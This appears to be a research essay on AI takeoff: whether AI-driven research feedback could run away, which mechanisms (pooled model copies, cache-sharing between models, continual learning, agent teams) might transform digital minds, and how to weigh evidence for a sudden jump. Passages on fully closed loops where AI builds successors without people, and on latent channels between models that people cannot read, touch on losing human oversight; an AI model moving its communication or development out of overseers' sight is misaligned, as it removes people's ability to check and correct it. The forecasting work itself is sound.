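The writer Ramez Naam accepts that AI is helping to improve AI and expects very rapid progress by the standards of almost any other technology. But in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), he estimates that the feedback would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. On the model he draws on, by Cunningham and colleagues, that means each ECI point now adds only about 1.5 to 3 per cent to research effort. At that rate, research effort would have risen by 27 to 60 per cent over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8, whereas Anthropic's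 staff reported a fourfold gain in their own productivity.

Naam argues from diminishing returns. Developers have kept up a steady pace only by increasing their resources exponentially, and he suggests that they may soon need better AI just to avoid slowing down. If research effort has to triple every year, a company with 1,000 researchers would need 243,000 after five years. No company can hire that many, so much of AI's contribution could go into replacing growth that used to come from hiring.

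Naam also wrote that there were no signs of runaway acceleration. METR's assessment, published six weeks later, shows that progress at one leading company had sped up, but it does not refute his estimate of the feedback. The 4 per cent a point implied by Cotra's tenfold gain over a year is only slightly above Naam's range, yet they draw very different conclusions. Much of their disagreement is about whether the response will stay that weak as AI takes over more of the work. Naam admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that he could be next.

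Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, doubts that automating tasks, even completely, will have such large effects. He was commenting on a chart from Anthropic that shows how much of its research work AI does at each of several levels of automation. Narayanan argues that when AI does nearly all tasks at the second-highest level, "it won't be a phase change". He compares this to programming, where AI already writes almost all of the code for many teams. Those teams still need people, they release software moderately faster, and it is unclear whether their users are better off.

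He expects the same in research. Once people understand a piece of work well enough to specify it as a task, they can hand it to AI. People will still have to do the work between tasks, which is essential but hard to define, and this will limit the overall pace. He adds that individual scientists have become more productive while science as a whole has slowed by most measures. AI could make this worse if everyone uses similar models and their ideas become more alike.

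METR's results mainly cover well-specified tasks, where Narayanan would expect AI to do best, so they do not settle the matter. However, programming may be a poor guide to AI research. A software company has to wait for customers to find its product useful, whereas an AI developer can use a better model in its own research the same day. Human bottlenecks can also shrink. If people have to do 10 per cent of the work, research can go at most ten times as fast, but if their share falls to 2 per cent, it can go up to fifty times as fast.

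In his July talk *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) said that his view of AI as a normal technology holds unless something like recursive self-improvement brings a discontinuity. He values the human bottleneck because it keeps people in control, and he thinks it would be better to regulate a fully closed loop, in which AI builds its successors without people, than to limit computing power.

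### A gradual crossing

If the feedback did cross its critical value, progress might not change noticeably at first. Suppose again that AI does all the research and the first doubling takes six months, and that *r* is 0.95 in one company and 1.05 in another. After two years, software would be about 14 times as good in the first company and 19 times as good in the second. METR's confidence interval for Anthropic, from 1.5 to 2.8, is far too wide to tell two such companies apart. If *r* stayed the same for ten years, software would be about 40,000 times as good in the first company and nearly 4 billion times as good in the second.

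That would be a phase change, even though neither company's progress jumps suddenly. A group whose culture crossed a critical value would have needed dozens of generations to notice, but AI software already doubles in quality in well under a year, so the two companies could diverge within a few years.

The divide is sharp only while *r* and the response of research effort stay constant. In practice, feedback could rise above 1 as AI takes over the last human tasks, then fall below 1 when experiments run short of computing power or the easy improvements run out. A company might make several years' progress in one year, then return to a slower pace.

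## What could do for digital minds what language did for humans?

Language let people share what they had learned, so knowledge could build up over generations. A comparable change in how digital minds learn or communicate could greatly increase their abilities, even if the feedback from AI research stayed below its critical value. The four main candidates are copies that pool what they learn, models that exchange internal states instead of words, systems that keep learning after release, and large teams that build on a shared record.

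### How to recognise a transition

Many changes make a mind somewhat better at what it already does. In *Transitions in cognitive evolution*, Barron, Halina and Klein (2023) call a change in how information flows through a nervous system a "major transition" only if it alters which abilities can evolve afterwards. They propose five in the history of animals. The first produced diffuse nerve nets, like the hydra's, and the second produced central brains. The third added feedback loops, and the fourth led to brains with many interacting loops, like those of vertebrates. The fifth produced the human brain, which can represent and change its own way of working.

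Feedback loops in the brain are an example of such a change. A nematode worm's brain mostly passes signals one way, from the senses to the muscles. An insect's brain also sends the results of later steps back to earlier ones, which can keep a signal active long enough for the insect to link events that happen at different times. A one-way network can imitate a loop only by adding another layer for each pass, which takes more space and energy.

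Voudouris, Barron and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Exploring Major Transitions in the Evolution of Biological Cognition* by training artificial neural networks to learn invented grammars. With size and resources held equal, networks with loops did better than one-way networks on the most complex grammars and could handle kinds of input that one-way networks could not. The networks with loops were also harder to train, which could be a barrier to such a transition. Networks modelled on the fourth transition did no better at learning grammars than networks without that structure, so a new pattern of information flow doesn't always bring new abilities.

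A transition in this sense can be slow. Barron and colleagues suggest that each new design spread because it did existing tasks more efficiently, and may have brought no new abilities at first. A new feature of digital minds could therefore meet their criterion without causing a phase change when it appeared. It would have to send information along a new route and eventually make possible something that scaling up the old design could not. Language did both, because one person's words can direct another's thinking, which lets a group do tasks too complex for any one member.

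Science in Public's *Five steps to a world of intelligent life*, a press release about work by Barron and colleagues, says AI has a long way to go before it joins the list. But the researchers note that ordinary computers can already modify their own programs, as the fifth transition requires, though few programs do this.

### Copies that pool what they learn

Computers can run exact copies of a digital mind, and Hinton (2023) explains in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* how these copies can share what they learn. Thousands of copies can each study different data and work out how to change their weights, the parameters that set the strength of their connections. If they all adopt the average change, each benefits from the data the others studied. People can't do this because no two brains have the same connections, so a learner has to imitate a teacher, which is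 slow.

In CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, Hinton says that copies of an AI model with a trillion connections exchange around a trillion bits each time they share what they have learned. Humans communicate at about 39 to 60 bits a second, according to the blog post *Does Biological Intelligence Have Any Advantages Over Digital Intelligence?*, so a person would have to talk nonstop for 530 to 810 years to pass on a trillion bits. The comparison exaggerates the difference in useful knowledge, since many of the bits that copies exchange are redundant.

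Developers already rely on this kind of pooling. To train a large model, they split the text among many copies, which average their changes after each small step. If all the copies start a step with the same weights, the average is the change one copy would have made after processing all the text for that step. Pooling makes training far faster, but one copy could have reached the same result with enough time. According to Hinton, pooling lets chatbots learn thousands of times more than any one person, so AI has already had much of the benefit.

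Copies are harder to combine once they have learned separately for a long time, for example if one has specialised in chemistry and another in law. Model merging tries to do this by combining their weights, often by simple averaging. The models need a shared starting point, as Song and Zheng (2026) explain in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*. Reordering the units in a layer doesn't change what a network does, as long as their connections move with them. Even ten units have 3.6 million possible orders, and two networks that started from different random values will almost never settle on the same one. Averaging their weights therefore mixes unrelated units and usually ruins the result. Specialists that began as copies of one trained model avoid this problem, because each unit keeps roughly its original role. However, the maximum harm from averaging them still grows with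 the square of the distance between their weights, so doubling the distance quadruples it.

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, measured how much merging helps. They trained specialists in nine subjects, including algebra, code and biology, from base models with between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters. They then tested 10,866 merged models. With *k* specialists, the average loss was close to

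*F* + *A*/(*k* + *b*),

where *b* is small and *F* is a floor that depends on the size of the base model. If *b* is zero, going from one specialist to five brings 80 per cent of all the improvement that merging could ever bring, and going to nine brings 89 per cent.

The gains level off because each specialist's changes count for only 1/*k* of the average. Adding specialists cancels out their individual quirks, but it also dilutes anything only one of them has learned. Human culture doesn't have this problem, since one person's discovery can reach everyone undiluted. *USA* (2026) shapes each specialist's changes during training to improve merging.

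Wang and colleagues found that merged models perform nearly as well as a model trained on all the subjects together, with a tiny fraction of the compute. This is useful, but so far merging hasn't produced abilities that joint training could not.

### Exchanging internal states

When one language model sends another a message in words, it has to convert its internal activity into tokens. A token from a vocabulary of 150,000 carries at most about 17 bits, while the internal state behind it consists of thousands of numbers. The receiver then has to build its own internal state from the tokens. Many newer methods skip the words and pass on the sender's cache, the working memory in which a transformer stores the information about earlier tokens that its attention heads use. *Beyond tokens* (2026), a survey of the field, mentions a public list of more than fifteen ways to exchange internal states.

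The best-known system is LatentMAS, which Zou, Qiu and colleagues (2025) describe in *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems*. Four copies of one model act as planner, critic, refiner and solver, and only the last writes any text. Across nine tests, LatentMAS was on average 2.8 per cent more accurate than a similar team that exchanged text. It was also about four times as fast and produced 71 per cent fewer tokens. On individual tests, its accuracy ranged from 1.6 points below the text-based team's to 5.4 points above. LatentMAS beat a single model by 14.6 per cent, but most of that gain also appeared when the agents used text.

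Different models can't use each other's caches directly, so Fu, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Cache-to-Cache*, trained a small network to convert one model's cache into a form that another could use. Models scored 3 to 5 percentage points higher this way than when they communicated through text, and were about two and a half times as fast. To find out where the gain came from, the researchers also paired a model with a copy of itself.

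| Set-up | Average score on four tests |
|---|---|
| Model with extra training, no partner | 41.5% |
| Model paired with a copy of itself | 46.4% |
| Model paired with a different model | 48.0% |

About three quarters of the improvement appeared without a second model's knowledge. The different partner added only about 1.5 points.

*Think Before You Speak* (Khare, 2026) mixed the caches of two models without a translator, because the models came from the same family and their caches had the same shape. On a science test, a model with 4 billion parameters scored 78.0 per cent alone and 86.6 per cent when its cache was mixed equally with that of an 8-billion-parameter model, which scored 85.0 per cent alone. On another test, the smaller model began its answer 12 times sooner with a shared cache than with a text message, but finished only about 1.5 times sooner. When the smaller model sent the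 message and the larger one answered, text gave better scores than cache sharing on all four tests.

A receiver may score higher without using the content of the message. Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026), in *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, tested for this by swapping messages in LatentMAS. In one experiment, the sender saw four invented names, each paired with a code word, and the receiver had to say which name went with a particular code word. The main model answered all 500 questions correctly in each of three runs when it received the right message, but scored only 23 to 25 per cent, about chance, when it received a similar message about unrelated pairs. This shows that the cache passed between agents can carry facts the receiver needs.

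On standard tests, which the receiver could attempt alone, the message's content made little difference. For the main family of models, scores with a message about a different question were within 2.8 points of scores with the right one. On medical exam questions, blanking out the message lowered scores by 14.7 points, but swapping it for a message about another question lowered them by only 0.4. Cheng and colleagues also tested the released version of Cache-to-Cache with the invented names and found no sign that it passed on the sender's facts.

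Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, found that the message's content helped more on a set of harder mathematics problems. LatentMAS raised one model's score by 15 points. When the message was about a different problem, the score still rose by 8.3 points, so the content accounted for the other 6.7. This result comes from a single run.

Sharing internal states gives models a new way to exchange information, but the experiments mostly show small gains in accuracy and large savings in time. If Barron and colleagues are right that transitions begin with efficiency, this could be an early stage of one. Language still has two advantages. It works between strangers, whereas ten models of different designs would need 90 translators, one for each combination of sender and receiver. Writing also remains useful after its author has gone, while a later model of a different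 design couldn't use a saved cache unless someone built a translator.

Large teams would bring further problems. *LatCom* (2026) finds that internal messages from several senders repeat much of the same information, which makes more work for the receiver. *HyLaT* (2026) combines internal states with text so that people can read part of the exchange, though not the internal states. Its developers could not test it in large teams because it doesn't work with standard software for running models.

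### Learning after release

A language model's weights normally stay fixed after release, even when the model picks up new information during a conversation. Software can save facts and instructions as notes for later conversations, but notes are worse at preserving skill, just as a page of advice doesn't make anyone a fluent violinist. Continual learning would change the weights while the model is in use, so that it could improve with practice.

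The main obstacle is that new learning tends to overwrite old learning, because the same weights store both. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025), Jessy Lin and colleagues taught a model new facts and then tested it on an older set of questions. Its score on the old questions fell by 89 per cent after ordinary training, and by 71 per cent after a common method that trains far fewer weights. They then used a model with a large bank of memory slots and updated only the slots that mattered much more for the new facts than for ordinary text. That model learned the new facts equally well, and its score on the old questions fell by only 11 per cent.

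In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues trained a model to write its own study notes. After training on its notes about a passage, the model could answer 47 per cent of questions about the passage without seeing it again, compared with 33.5 per cent after training on the passage itself. But it gradually forgot earlier passages as it trained on new ones.

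Even slow forgetting limits how much a system can accumulate, as it does in models of human culture. A system that learned the same amount in every round but forgot 11 per cent of what it knew each time would level off at about nine rounds' worth of learning.

Continual learning would let a system update its weights from its daily work. Companies can already use records of past work to train their next model, but that takes months and may leave out knowledge that belongs to a single customer. A system that learned on the job could get steadily better at one long project, as an employee does.

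The effect could be much larger if copies also pooled what they learned. If 10,000 copies each worked for a day and shared everything, each would gain about 27 years of experience in a day. Nobody has shown that this is possible. The merging experiments suggest that the benefit would level off long before 10,000 copies, because simple averaging dilutes what each copy learned. Many copies would also learn the same lessons, so the pooled experience would be worth less than 27 years.

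### Teams with a shared record

Teams of AI agents can already build on one another's work through ordinary files. In mathematics, this can resemble cumulative culture with almost perfect copying. An agent proves a small result in a formal language, and a program checks every step. The result then goes into a library, where any other agent can use it without proving it again. A checked proof can still prove the wrong statement, so someone has to check that each statement means what the team intended.

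Adding agents does not by itself meet Barron and colleagues' criterion. If 36 agents finish a project in ten days without wasting effort, a single agent of the same ability could finish it in about a year, as long as it could store and reuse its results. Working as a team saves time, and a shared library of results keeps the agents from solving the same problem twice. Human mathematicians have long had libraries too, so the agents share information in the same way humans do, only faster.

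Automatic checkers are less common outside mathematics and programming, so mistakes can spread through a team. Zhang and Emu cite a 2025 analysis by Mert Cemri and colleagues, who studied more than 1,600 records of agent teams at work and found that the teams often did only minimally better than single agents. Models have improved a great deal since then, but communication can still fail. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026) lists three requirements: the form of the message must preserve the necessary information, the sender must choose the relevant evidence, and the receiver must use it correctly.

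Agents that share only probабilities can leave out all the information that matters. Suppose a safe opens if and only if two switches are in the same position, and each of two agents can see a different switch. If neither knows anything about the other's switch, both will correctly report a 50 per cent chance that the safe will open. Averaging their reports still gives 50 per cent, but if they tell each other the positions of their switches, they will know whether it will open. A larger team that exchanged only probabilities would have the same problem.

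### Is the largest gain already in the past?

As Pope pointed out, language models start with what people have already written down. Developers can also copy everything a model has learned within minutes. On this view, AI already has the benefits of the human transition, and any remaining improvements in sharing knowledge will be smaller. This fits Vinding's argument that a mind can't repeat the step from having no language to having one.

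Current technology also makes gradual change more likely. Developers already pool learning during training and merge specialised models afterwards. AI systems keep notes between conversations and work in teams, and researchers have built several ways for them to exchange internal states. As each of these methods improves, it should bring part of the eventual benefit.

Language and writing leave out much of what people know. When an experienced surgeon or engineer dies, skills that no textbook contains are lost. Digital minds can avoid that loss, because copying a model also copies skills it could not put into words. But those skills come almost entirely from training before release, and developers still lack a reliable way to add what thousands of copies learn at work. Continual learning, combined with pooling what the copies learn, is therefore the strongest candidate for a new transition,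 although the evidence is limited to small experiments on its separate parts.

Such a method could have a sudden effect if it arrived when a huge number of copies were already at work. The size of the jump would depend on how much of the copies' experience had already been captured by cruder methods, such as notes and periodic retraining. If those methods had captured 80 per cent of what the copies could usefully learn, a perfect method would increase the amount captured by only a quarter, but if they had captured 10 per cent, it would increase the amount tenfold.

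## What would count as evidence for or against a coming jump?

People who expect a sudden transition in AI and people who expect steady progress often cite the same events. An event can help decide between them only if they expected different things beforehand. In an online discussion with Cotra and Yudkowsky, Christiano asked Yudkowsky whether a graph of chess programs' strength over time would show a noticeable jump from neural networks. To answer such a question, a person has to draw from their general outlook a prediction that data can contradict.

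### Five hypotheses and their predictions

AI progress has already sped up at least once, so "smooth progress" here means that the current rate continues.

| Hypothesis | General capability indexes | Single benchmarks | Measurements inside the developer | Gap between the leader and the rest | Economic results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth progress | Stay on the current line | Rise steeply, each at a different time | Research keeps its current pace | Stays at a few months | Keep growing at their current rate |
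| Slope change | Bend once, with no step | Saturate sooner after launch than before | One lasting change, such as faster growth in computing power | Stays small if rivals change too | Growth speeds up after a delay |
| One-off jump from a new method | Rise in one step, then return to the old rate | Many unrelated ones rise together | Small trials of the method beat much larger models | Opens suddenly, then closes as rivals copy the method | One burst of growth, limited by the supply of computing power |
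| Threshold effect | Stay on the current line | One kind of task goes from failure to success | Reliability on each step rises smoothly | Large in results, small in ability | Sudden demand for one kind of work |
| Runaway feedback | Bend upwards again and again | Each generation saturates faster than the last | Each doubling of software quality takes less time than the one before | Widens if the leader keeps its best models to itself | Lag behind ability |

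Several of these could happen at once. A slope change and the early stage of runaway feedback are the hardest to tell apart, because both begin with a single bend in the trend. A second bend without a new outside cause, such as extra spending, would be evidence for feedback.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) provides a baseline for the gap between developers. On its scale, the leading systems gained about 0.55 units a year. The ten best models, which came from several companies, were within about 0.2 units of one another, or roughly four months of progress. A lead of more than a year over every rival would therefore be hard to explain by smooth progress. But these comparisons mostly cover released models, so a company that held back its best system could have a much larger lead than they show.

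Revenue growth can speed up without any change in the technology. Todd found that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, leaving out Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold annual rate in the first months of 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so combined growth sped up as Anthropic's share of the total rose. Suppose one company earns $10 billion and grows at a steady 3.5-fold a year, while another earns $1 billion and grows at a steady tenfold. Their combined revenue grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third.

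### How much should an observation count?

Suppose someone gives a coming jump a 20 per cent chance, then sees something that is twice as likely if a jump is coming (60 per cent) as if it is not (30 per cent). In 100 such situations, a jump is coming in 20, and the observation occurs in 12 of those. It also occurs in 24 of the 80 where no jump is coming. A jump is therefore coming in 12 of the 36 situations where the observation occurs, so the probability rises from 20 to 33 per cent.

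If a result would be evidence for a jump, its absence must be evidence against one. In this example, a jump is coming in only 8 of the 64 cases where the observation doesn't occur, so its absence lowers the probability to 12.5 per cent.

Christiano and Yudkowsky set up a test of this kind in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022). Christiano gave an 8 per cent chance that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while Yudkowsky gave at least 16 per cent. At 16 per cent, a gold would favour Yudkowsky's forecast by 2 to 1, and no gold would favour Christiano's by only 1.1 to 1 (92 against 84). Christiano also wrote that a gold might raise his probability of a "hard" (very sudden) takeoff from 30 to 50 per cent, which implies a likelihood ratio of about 2.3 to 1. After AI systems reached gold-medal scores in July 2025, he accepted that he had lost.

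He had also said that the result had little bearing on whether trends continue, because automated theorem proving had almost no trend to extend, and that it was weak evidence about progress in crowded fields, because few people had worked on this one. One reader thought a ratio of about 1.05 was more reasonable than 2 for outsiders deciding whose judgement to trust, because neither man had spent long on his forecast, and Christiano largely agreed.

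### Striking results that prove little

Many dramatic results would happen whether or not a jump was coming. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites gains in one year of 49 percentage points on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, and 67 points on SWE-bench, a test of programming. Yet time horizons had been growing at a roughly steady rate, perhaps somewhat faster from 2024. Designers of benchmarks choose questions that current models get wrong, so steady progress makes scores rise quickly on one test after another.

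Suppose there are 40 well-known benchmarks, and in a year of smooth progress each has an independent 5 per cent chance of such a leap. The chance that at least one of them leaps is 87 per cent. If a jump in general ability raised each benchmark's chance to 20 per cent, at least one leap would be almost certain. Seeing at least one leap is therefore only about 1.15 times as likely with a jump as without one, which would raise a 20 per cent estimate of the chance of a jump to about 22 per cent.

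The number of leaps across all 40 benchmarks would be much better evidence than the most dramatic single result. Smooth progress should produce about two leaps, and a jump about eight. If the benchmarks were independent, exactly eight leaps would favour a jump by about 270 to 1. The true ratio would be far smaller because one strong model raises many scores together, but the count would still be more useful than the single result.

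Ho and colleagues used simulated data to test how well a capability index, which combines many tests, could detect a sudden acceleration in AI progress. When the pace of progress doubled, their method reliably detected the change within two or three months, as long as the speed-up affected every model and the scores were only moderately noisy. It also raised false alarms in an average of 38 per cent of simulations with no acceleration. Even if the method caught every real acceleration, an alarm would be only about 2.6 times (1/0.38) as likely with an acceleration as without one, enough to raise a 20 per cent estimate that progress had accelerated to about 40 per cent.

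On real scores, the method found that progress became 1.95 times as fast from April 2024. The researchers had set the alarm to go off when progress became twice as fast, so it would not have gone off.

### Tests that could tell the hypotheses apart

Predictions are more useful when forecasters register them in advance, with exact wording and intermediate steps. *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, gives Anthropic some credit for making a prediction but faults it on both the wording and the intermediate steps. Without intermediate steps, nobody can learn much from a forecast until its final date.

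The measure also has to keep working until that date. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest 50 per cent time horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year, with an 80 per cent chance that it would be below 40 hours. By March, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) had raised the forecast to more than 100 hours, because Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours (95 per cent confidence interval 5.3 to 66). METR's tasks can't reliably measure horizons of more than 100 hours, so if the new forecast is right, they could not show how wrong the January one was.

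AI Impacts, which is sceptical of a coming jump, has said it would think one more likely if recent AI progress included a substantial jump on a measure that people had already been trying to improve. The earlier effort matters because a neglected measure can improve suddenly as soon as anyone works on it.

Several measures are better than one, provided they don't all share the same bias. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that time horizons are about 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy to check with few resources than on METR's tasks. Its author had expected a factor of about four. On randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies, horizons are two or three times shorter than on METR's. A jump on all three kinds of task would suggest a general change, while a jump only on the easily checked ones might come from training aimed at them.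 Three independent observations, each with a likelihood ratio of 2, would raise a 20 per cent estimate to 67 per cent. If all three repeated the same information, the estimate would rise only to 33 per cent.

Evaluators can also score the same answers both by the share of tasks completed and by accuracy on single steps. If task completion jumps while single-step accuracy follows its old trend, the jump is a threshold effect. If both depart from their trends together, the model itself has probably changed.

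If one small model fails to learn a skill, that may be bad luck, and the share of training runs that succeed at that size could still be high. Repeating the run puts a limit on that share. Ten failures out of ten are just compatible with a success rate of 26 per cent, which would produce that result about 5 per cent of the time. Thirty failures would lower the limit to about 10 per cent. Developers can train thirty small models, though they can't afford to do the same with their largest.

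We can then use small models to forecast how a large one will perform. The forecast's typical error determines how large a surprise must be to count as evidence. The standard method that van Adrichem and colleagues tested was typically off by about 20 points, so a 20-point surprise would be ordinary. With their much more accurate hints, the same surprise would be a strong sign that the large model had gained something the small ones lacked.

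### A forecast that missed

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project's most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4 per cent chance to the 1.7-fold speed-up that the group inferred from METR's assessment in November. The miss is evidence against the model's account of how AI speeds up research. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) had predicted full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model. A significant reason was its lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before that point. Lifland and colleagues calculate that the speed-up they inferred is five months ahead of the original *AI 2027* scenario, so the group's older view was closer on this point. They looked for the cause of the error but reached no firm conclusion.

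Some warnings came before August. In May, METR (2026) criticised an Anthropic risk report for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. In July, Kwa's calculation suggested a large gain in researchers' output at Anthropic.

How strongly the miss counts against the group's model depends on what rival models predicted. If a rival had given the speed-up a 40 per cent chance, the likelihood ratio would be at least 10 in the rival's favour. But nobody observed the speed-up directly, and the METR estimates behind it are uncertain. Suppose such an estimate comes out at 1.7 or more 80 per cent of the time when the true figure is that high, and 15 per cent of the time when it is lower. The probability of an estimate of 1.7 or more would then be about 18 per cent under the group's model and 41 per cent under the rival, a ratio of only 2.3.

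The missed forecast is a reason to expect faster progress than the old model predicted, but it does little to distinguish a slope change from runaway feedback, because a 1.7-fold speed-up fits both. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster will see one in 25 events given a 4 per cent chance come true, so the whole record matters, including errors in the other direction, such as the jump that Greenblatt had thought possible in 2025.

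### What a smooth record can't rule out

The density of cooling water gives almost no hint that the water is about to freeze. Past AI progress is similarly uninformative about a coming transition if the cause of that transition has not yet occurred. Suppose one person expects progress to stay smooth until AI can do research without people and then become explosive, while another expects it to stay smooth permanently. Both predict the same data until AI reaches that point, so the likelihood ratio between their views is 1, and a longer record of smooth progress before then favors neither.

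A record of smooth progress is better evidence about causes that have already had many chances to produce a jump than about new ones. Suppose developers have introduced ten important training methods and none has caused a large jump. If each had a 20 per cent chance of causing one, there would be an 11 per cent chance of seeing no jumps. If each had a 2 per cent chance, there would be an 82 per cent chance of seeing none. The record therefore favours the lower figure by more than 7 to 1. But it provides little evidence about a kind of change that none of the ten involved, such as continuing to update a model's weights after release.

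Fitting curves to past results doesn't solve the problem. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* fitted four curves to the results of models up to GPT-5.2 on METR's tasks. All four fitted about equally well, but they gave very different dates for when AI would complete much longer tasks with a 50% success rate.

| Curve for ability | Tasks that take a person a month | Tasks that take a person 125 years |
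|---|---|---|
| Straight line (steady doubling of task length) | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| S-curve that levels off | almost never | almost never |

One commenter objected that older models, back to GPT-2, would fit some of these curves badly. The author added the older data, and the overall result hardly changed. The author also tried a curve that rises to infinity on a particular date, but the data barely moved the estimated date from the initial assumption. In January, METR (2026) similarly warned that the AI Futures Project's forecasts depended heavily on how far the growth of time horizons would outpace steady doubling, and that there was little data on this.

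### What could give a warning

Researchers can get advance warning of a transition if they can measure its cause while that cause is still too weak to have its full effect. In late 1942, Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago built the first nuclear reactor by stacking layers of graphite and uranium. The neutron count rose as the pile grew, and the physicists used that rise to predict roughly which layer would make the chain reaction self-sustaining.

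Researchers can make a similar check on feedback in AI research. Feedback of strength *k* eventually multiplies the pace of software progress by at least 1/(1 − *k*), so once the pace settles, it puts an upper limit on *k*. If software progress had settled at two to three times its old pace, the range Cotra uses, *k* would be at most 0.5 to 0.67. The pace is still changing, so *k* could already be higher. Repeated estimates would help show whether it was approaching 1.

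Experiments would estimate AI's contribution to research better than surveys do. In its May review, METR found that Anthropic's staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because the sample was small and people have difficulty judging how much AI helps them. A developer could instead withhold AI tools from randomly chosen projects, or give teams with the same tools different amounts of computing power. The results would show how much research the AI adds and how soon a shortage of computing power would hold research back. AI Impacts doubts that the feedback will run away, but has written that it would find the argument strong if there were good reason to expect unusually fast and lasting feedback, and if models of the measured relationships implied very fast growth.

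For a new learning method, the most useful early sign would be how its advantage over the old one changes with model size. Suppose the new method needs as much computing power as the old one to train a small model, half as much for a medium-sized model and a fifth as much for a larger one. A developer who then used it in a very large training run could get a jump in ability that was foreseeable from the smaller trials. For continual learning, researchers could test whether the benefit of pooling what copies learn keeps growing with the number of copies or levels off after the first few, as it does when they merge models by averaging.

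A method that nobody has thought of can't give this kind of warning. The earliest evidence about methods already under test will be inside the companies, where outsiders may not see it, just as they couldn't see most of the key evidence behind METR's assessment of Anthropic.
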